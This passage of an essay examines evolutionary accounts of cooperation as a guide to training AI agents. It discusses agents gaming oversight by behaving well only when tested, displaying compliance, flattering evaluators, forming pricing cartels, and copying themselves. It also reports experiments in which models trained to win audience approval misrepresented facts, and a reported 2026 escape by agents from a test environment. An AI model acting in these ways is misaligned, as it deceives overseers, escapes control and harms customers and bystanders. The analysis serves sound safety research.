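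Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues cite research on domestication and shared infant care mainly as a warning. Among social mammals, as group members become more closely related, infants get more help from others and aggression declines, but brains also get smaller. Domesticated mammals are also friendly and small-brained. The researchers suggest that clever individuals are harder to control in a tightly integrated group, so selection favours simpler ones. If the same happened to AI agents, selecting only for harmony could produce agents that work together smoothly but stop discovering anything.

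Dafoe and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, also treat cooperation as a foundation of human success. They want more research on common-payoff and mixed-motive games, and on four abilities: understanding others, communicating, making believable commitments and building institutions. Their main reason is that AI systems will have to cooperate with people and with one another, which can be true even if cooperative training does nothing for general intelligence.

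Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2020), in *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior*, draw on research into how changing environments shaped human behaviour. They recommend environments that change fast enough to make learning worthwhile but not so fast that earlier experience becomes useless. They also use Tomasello's interdependence hypothesis to argue that, if human cooperation began in stag hunts, researchers have spent too much time on dilemmas in which each player gains by cheating.

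Designers who train agents on a stag hunt can adjust the reward for foraging alone. Suppose each partner in a successful joint hunt gets 4, a failed joint hunt brings nothing, and foraging alone brings 3. Joining the hunt is then the better choice on average only if the partner is more than 75 per cent likely to turn up. If foraging alone brings 1, the threshold falls to 25 per cent. Designers could therefore start with a low reward for foraging alone, so that agents discover teamwork easily, and gradually raise it so that they need more reliable partners. But Tomasello's foragers also had to divide the meat, and some could have taken more than their share, so his account doesn't support removing conflicts of interest altogether.

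### Turning the mechanisms into training methods

None of these proposals derives a training method from self-domestication or cooperative breeding. Deriving one requires extrapolating from the biology, and each mechanism suggests a different method.

Selection against reactive aggression suggests screening out hostile responses. Evaluators could insult an agent, obstruct it or cheat it, and then penalise retaliation or discard the versions that retaliate. But retaliation also makes cheating unprofitable in a repeated game. In the foragers' dilemma, an agent that always shares gets 0 in every round against a partner that always keeps. Designers would have to penalise excessive retaliation without teaching agents never to retaliate.

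A bigger problem is that self-domestication, as Wrangham describes it, left humans very capable of planned killing. An AI system selected in the same way might stay calm when provoked and still carry out a harmful plan, and tests of its reactions to provocation would not reveal this.

Designers also have to decide what to reward. The Russian fox breeders selected for attraction to people as well as for not biting, and the equivalent in AI would be to reward eagerness to please. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that developers already select AI systems for satisfying their users, so the systems are more likely to become sycophantic than domineering. It warns that such systems could confirm people's unrealistic beliefs and make them more extreme. A test of friendliness would not detect this harm, because an agent that never attacks anyone and agrees with everyone would pass.

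The cooperative breeding account suggests rewarding agents partly for other agents' outcomes. To encourage something like proactive prosociality, the rewards would have to count benefits to agents that had not asked for help and could not return it. Otherwise, an agent could do well by helping only when asked, or by helping only agents that could help it in return.

The infants' route suggests making learners depend on several teachers. The teachers could know different things and respond to different kinds of request, so the learner would have to work out whom to ask and how. Researchers could test whether the number of teachers matters by giving one group of learners a single teacher and another group several, while keeping the total amount of help the same. Studies of babies and marmosets have not separated the effect of the number of helpers from the effect of the amount of help.

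Learners that need their teachers' approval may also learn to flatter each teacher. One safeguard would be to judge learners by what they can later do alone.

### Whether shared payoffs create a wish to help

Both hypotheses concern motives more than payoffs. Human ancestors became calmer or more willing to help, but their interests still conflicted. Putting agents in a common-payoff game changes their payoffs but may not give them anything like a wish to help. Two agents pushing a log for a shared reward don't need to care about each other, because whatever benefits one benefits the other.

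The group service test, which researchers used on monkeys and magpies, could be adapted to check whether an agent's helpfulness outlasts the shared reward it was trained with. After training, researchers would stop the agent from learning further and put it where it could deliver something useful to a partner but gain nothing itself. In a control condition, the same action would deliver nothing. The agent would pass if it acted much more often when its partner benefited than in the control condition.

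The evolutionary accounts suggest including some training games in which helping lowers the helper's own reward. If helping always raises it, selfish and helpful agents behave alike, and training can't favour one over the other.

### Which abilities come first

Human cooperation also developed in apes that already understood a good deal about goals and rivals. Moll and Tomasello think social competition did much to produce these abilities. Human evolution is therefore not a precedent for creating intelligence through cooperation alone.

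The order in which abilities evolved need not be the best order for teaching them, so the evolutionary order doesn't establish that agents should compete first and cooperate later. Language models also have a different starting point from apes, because they first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which describes both rivalry and teamwork.

Marmosets give food without being asked but understand little about what others see, so generosity alone doesn't produce shared intentionality. Shared rewards may likewise achieve little for AI agents until they can predict what their partners will do.

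Researchers could test the effect of order by giving agents the same amounts of competitive and cooperative training in different orders. Yuan's language models did best in both group settings after training on a mixture of games, but the margins were small and the published comparison doesn't show whether order mattered. For now, the result supports mixing the games more than it supports any particular order.

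### Cooperation within groups

Wrangham uses the word **groupishness** for the human tendency to help unrelated group members, conform to the group's norms, and care about fairness and reputation. These tendencies apply within the group, and the same people may raid their neighbours. Tomasello's account includes competition between groups as an important step in human evolution.

Agents that always train in fixed teams might similarly learn to help teammates and ignore the harm they do to everyone else. The hiders in hide-and-seek built shelters together, but they had no reason to consider anyone outside their team. Changing the teams between games would stop agents from relying on permanent allies, but it would not protect people who never play, such as a company's customers.

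To protect bystanders who can neither reward nor punish the agents, designers could include such bystanders in the training environment and reduce the agents' rewards when the bystanders suffer losses. Nothing in the evolutionary accounts suggests that agents would develop concern for these bystanders without such a penalty. In those accounts, helpers cared for infants in their own group, and foragers had a stake in the welfare of partners they would need again.

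### Cooperation under threat

Wrangham argues that people accept the burdens of groupishness to protect themselves from punishment, including execution. If he is right, training that copied only the selection for friendliness in human evolution would leave out the threat of punishment that made cooperation stable.

Designers can impose penalties without killing anything, but agents may learn to avoid the penalty instead of the behaviour. Suppose a harmful act gains an agent 1 point and brings a penalty of 5 if evaluators detect it. If they detect it 90 per cent of the time in tests, the act loses the agent 3.5 points on average. If they detect it only 10 per cent of the time in ordinary use, it gains the agent 0.5 points on average. An agent that can tell the two situations apart therefore scores highest by committing the act only in ordinary use.

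*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a related problem in which humans restrict the copying of AI systems they judge to be self-directed, and the systems inherit one of four types: self-direction, compliance, display or escape. If "display" means appearing to comply, evaluators who see only behaviour may struggle to distinguish it from real compliance. The paper also raises the question of whether alignment produced by human control would last once AI systems could replicate without human decisions.

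Wrangham's mechanism also depends on weaker individuals being able to overpower the strongest at little risk to themselves. Human supervisors might lose that ability if an agent became much more capable than they were. Punishers also enforce whatever they want. According to Wrangham, a person could be killed for supposedly bringing bad luck, and coalitions that enforce such beliefs select for conformity as well as kindness.

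The evolutionary accounts suggest using penalties early in training, then testing whether good behaviour continues after the penalties end. The tests should include situations that agents can't easily recognise as tests.

### Competing for approval

Some direct evidence suggests competitive training can make language models less honest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, election messages from candidate biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each task they used 1,024 real source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

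During training, a model wrote two versions of a message. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 audience members with different personalities, who commented on the versions and chose the one they preferred. In the simpler method, the model learned to imitate the winning version. In the second, "text feedback", it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

The researchers then compared each trained model with its original version. GPT-4o also checked the messages for harmful content. With text feedback, the results were:

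| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales: win rate** | 50% | 50.5% | 50% | 55.9% |
| Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| **Elections: win rate** | 50% | 53.0% | 50% | 54.9% |
| Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| **Social media: win rate** | 50% | 57.5% | 50% | 52.4% |
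| Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

Nine of the ten rates of harmful content rose, although the researchers had told the models to be truthful. One model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone.

Most of the changes were small. Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose by 40 per cent, but that is about 13 misleading pitches out of 1,024 instead of nine. Its social media disinformation rose more substantially, by 189 per cent, but Llama's fell on the same task. The abstract makes the results look more consistent than they were by pairing some gains with harms from a different model or training method. Populist rhetoric is also a questionable measure of harm, since a populist message may be true.

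El and Zou repeated the experiment with audiences described only by features such as age, income and education. On average, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still increased, but election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The results therefore depend partly on the audience.

The improvement in persuasion carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons. El and Zou point out that real customers may know enough to reject false claims, so training on their choices might produce less dishonesty than training on the choices of simulated customers.

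The experiment had no cooperative comparison, which is its main limitation as a guide to choosing between competitive and cooperative training. A seller with no rivals might also learn to exaggerate if it were rewarded for every sale. The cause may be that the reward depended on whether customers liked the pitch, not on whether it was true. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could train some models to beat a rival and others to reach a fixed sales target, each with and without a penalty for false claims.

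Other competitive experiments don't show whether competitive training changes a model's honesty. Liu and colleagues tested their self-play models on reasoning, which would not reveal such a change. O'Neill's models won more often when told to deceive, but that experiment involved no training.

### Collusion

Cooperation can also harm people outside the group. Suppose two AI systems sell the same product to 12 customers. Each sale brings a profit of 3 at the high price or 2 at the low price. Customers choose the cheaper seller, or divide equally if the prices are the same:

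| | High price | Low price |
|---|---|---|
| **High price** | 18, 18 | 0, 24 |
| **Low price** | 24, 0 | 12, 12 |

For the sellers, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means charging the high price. If they play repeatedly and punish price cuts permanently, they can keep prices high as long as the discount factor is at least 0.5, as in the foragers' game. Agents that learn to overcome social dilemmas may therefore also learn to form cartels.

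*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano and colleagues, 2020) reports that simple learning programs in simulated markets came to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. The programs answered a rival's price cut with cuts of their own and then gradually returned to high prices.

Rewards that include other agents' outcomes can make the problem worse. If each seller's reward includes half the other's profit, keeping a shared high price is worth 27 (18 + 9) and undercutting only 24, so high prices can last even without a threat of retaliation. High prices cost the customers 12 more in total, so if the reward also subtracts half that amount, keeping the high price is worth 21 and undercutting is again the better choice.

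The example also shows why neither competition nor cooperation is always safer. Competition between sellers protects customers from high prices, but in El and Zou's experiment it encouraged misleading pitches. Customers lost out through high prices in one case and misleading pitches in the other because the agents' rewards did not include the harm to them.

Agents could also collude by helping one another get past security controls. In July 2026, an autonomous system of AI agents running on OpenAI models broke out of its isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Dafoe and colleagues had warned in 2020 that cooperative abilities could help agents exclude or exploit outsiders. Evaluators therefore need to test groups of agents as well as individuals, and to include tasks on which the agents should refuse to cooperate.

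### Maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed at a conference in August 2025 that developers should give AI systems something like maternal instincts. A baby's influence over its mother was the only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He argued that if advanced AI systems cared about people in this way, most would not want to lose the instinct, but he acknowledged that he didn't know how to build it.

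Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected at the same conference that this was the wrong way to frame the goal, and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection points to a real difference between care and obedience. A good mother often overrules her child, and adults might not want an AI system to treat them the same way.

Biology gives the proposal some support. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe how the hormone oxytocin helps mammal mothers and infants become attached. Friendships, pair bonds and cooperation in groups reuse much of the same system, so parental care can provide a basis for wider concern.

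The cooperative breeding hypothesis makes the analogy with maternal instinct less reassuring. Hrdy and Burkart argue that a human mother's commitment came to depend partly on how much help she had. If an AI system's concern for people is modeled on that human instinct, it could also depend on circumstances.

Because infants carry their mothers' genes, selection favoured mothers who responded to them. Infants did not create this devotion by being persuasive. AI systems have no such inherited stake in people, so developers would have to produce concern for people through training, then check that it was real, which again means distinguishing a motive from a convincing display.

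### Domestication or natural selection

Who decides which AI systems survive will partly determine how much those systems come to resemble evolved animals. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection would make AI systems selfish and power-seeking. He based his argument on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some kinds leave more copies than others, and copies resemble their originals.

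Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dog breeding satisfies the same conditions. Breeders have made many dogs gentle by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. AI developers likewise decide which systems to build, copy and release, so Boudry and Friederich regard AI as domesticated. Developers also borrow ideas from competitors and redesign systems in large steps, whereas natural selection mostly works through small changes within a lineage.

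Boudry and Friederich caution that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Boudry and Friederich's definition depends on human control over copying, whatever temperament results, while Wrangham defines domestication as a reduced tendency to reactive aggression. A military AI system could therefore be domesticated by the first definition but not by the second.

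Hendrycks expects competition between companies to undermine this control, because each will adopt the most effective agents even if they are deceptive. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite commercial competition, partly because customers and regulators demanded it. They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its workings are hard to understand.

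El and Zou's experiment shows another limit to the comparison with breeding. The simulated customers deliberately chose the pitches they preferred, but their choices sometimes favoured misleading claims, which they probably would not have wanted. This shows that intelligent agents can select for harmful traits when they can't see what they are selecting, although the harm here was not the selfishness or desire for power that Hendrycks fears.

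Müller, Steels and Szathmáry raised a similar concern in a 2026 paper on AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. According to The Living Library's summary, *Evolvable AI*, the paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that selecting for greater cognitive capacity may itself weaken human control.

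Boudry responded that AI is still firmly domesticated. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because evaluators judge complex systems by their behaviour and may miss rare failures. A system that fails catastrophically once in every 100,000 uses has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 tests without a failure, but would fail about 100 times in ten million uses.

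In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that people bred animals by outward traits for thousands of years without understanding genetics. They did, but developers can copy a faulty AI system millions of times, while an undetected fault in one dog affects only the few people around it. Boudry also says that language models only appear to deceive, because they have no stake in their own survival. A customer who buys the "silicone" watch case is misled either way, though the distinction may matter for predicting whether the models will seek power.

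The two sides are much closer on open ecosystems. Müller and colleagues cite reports that existing AI systems have copied themselves without explicit instructions, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to have measurable criteria for when a system can evolve well enough to need such controls.

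Training environments can move from domestication towards natural selection. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe Malthusian reinforcement learning, in which groups of agents grow or shrink according to how much reward they earn. People still run the simulation, so the agents remain domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's criterion. But if designers let agents multiply according to their own success, selection will favour any behaviour that earns reward in that environment, including deception and collusion if the designers have failed to penalise them.
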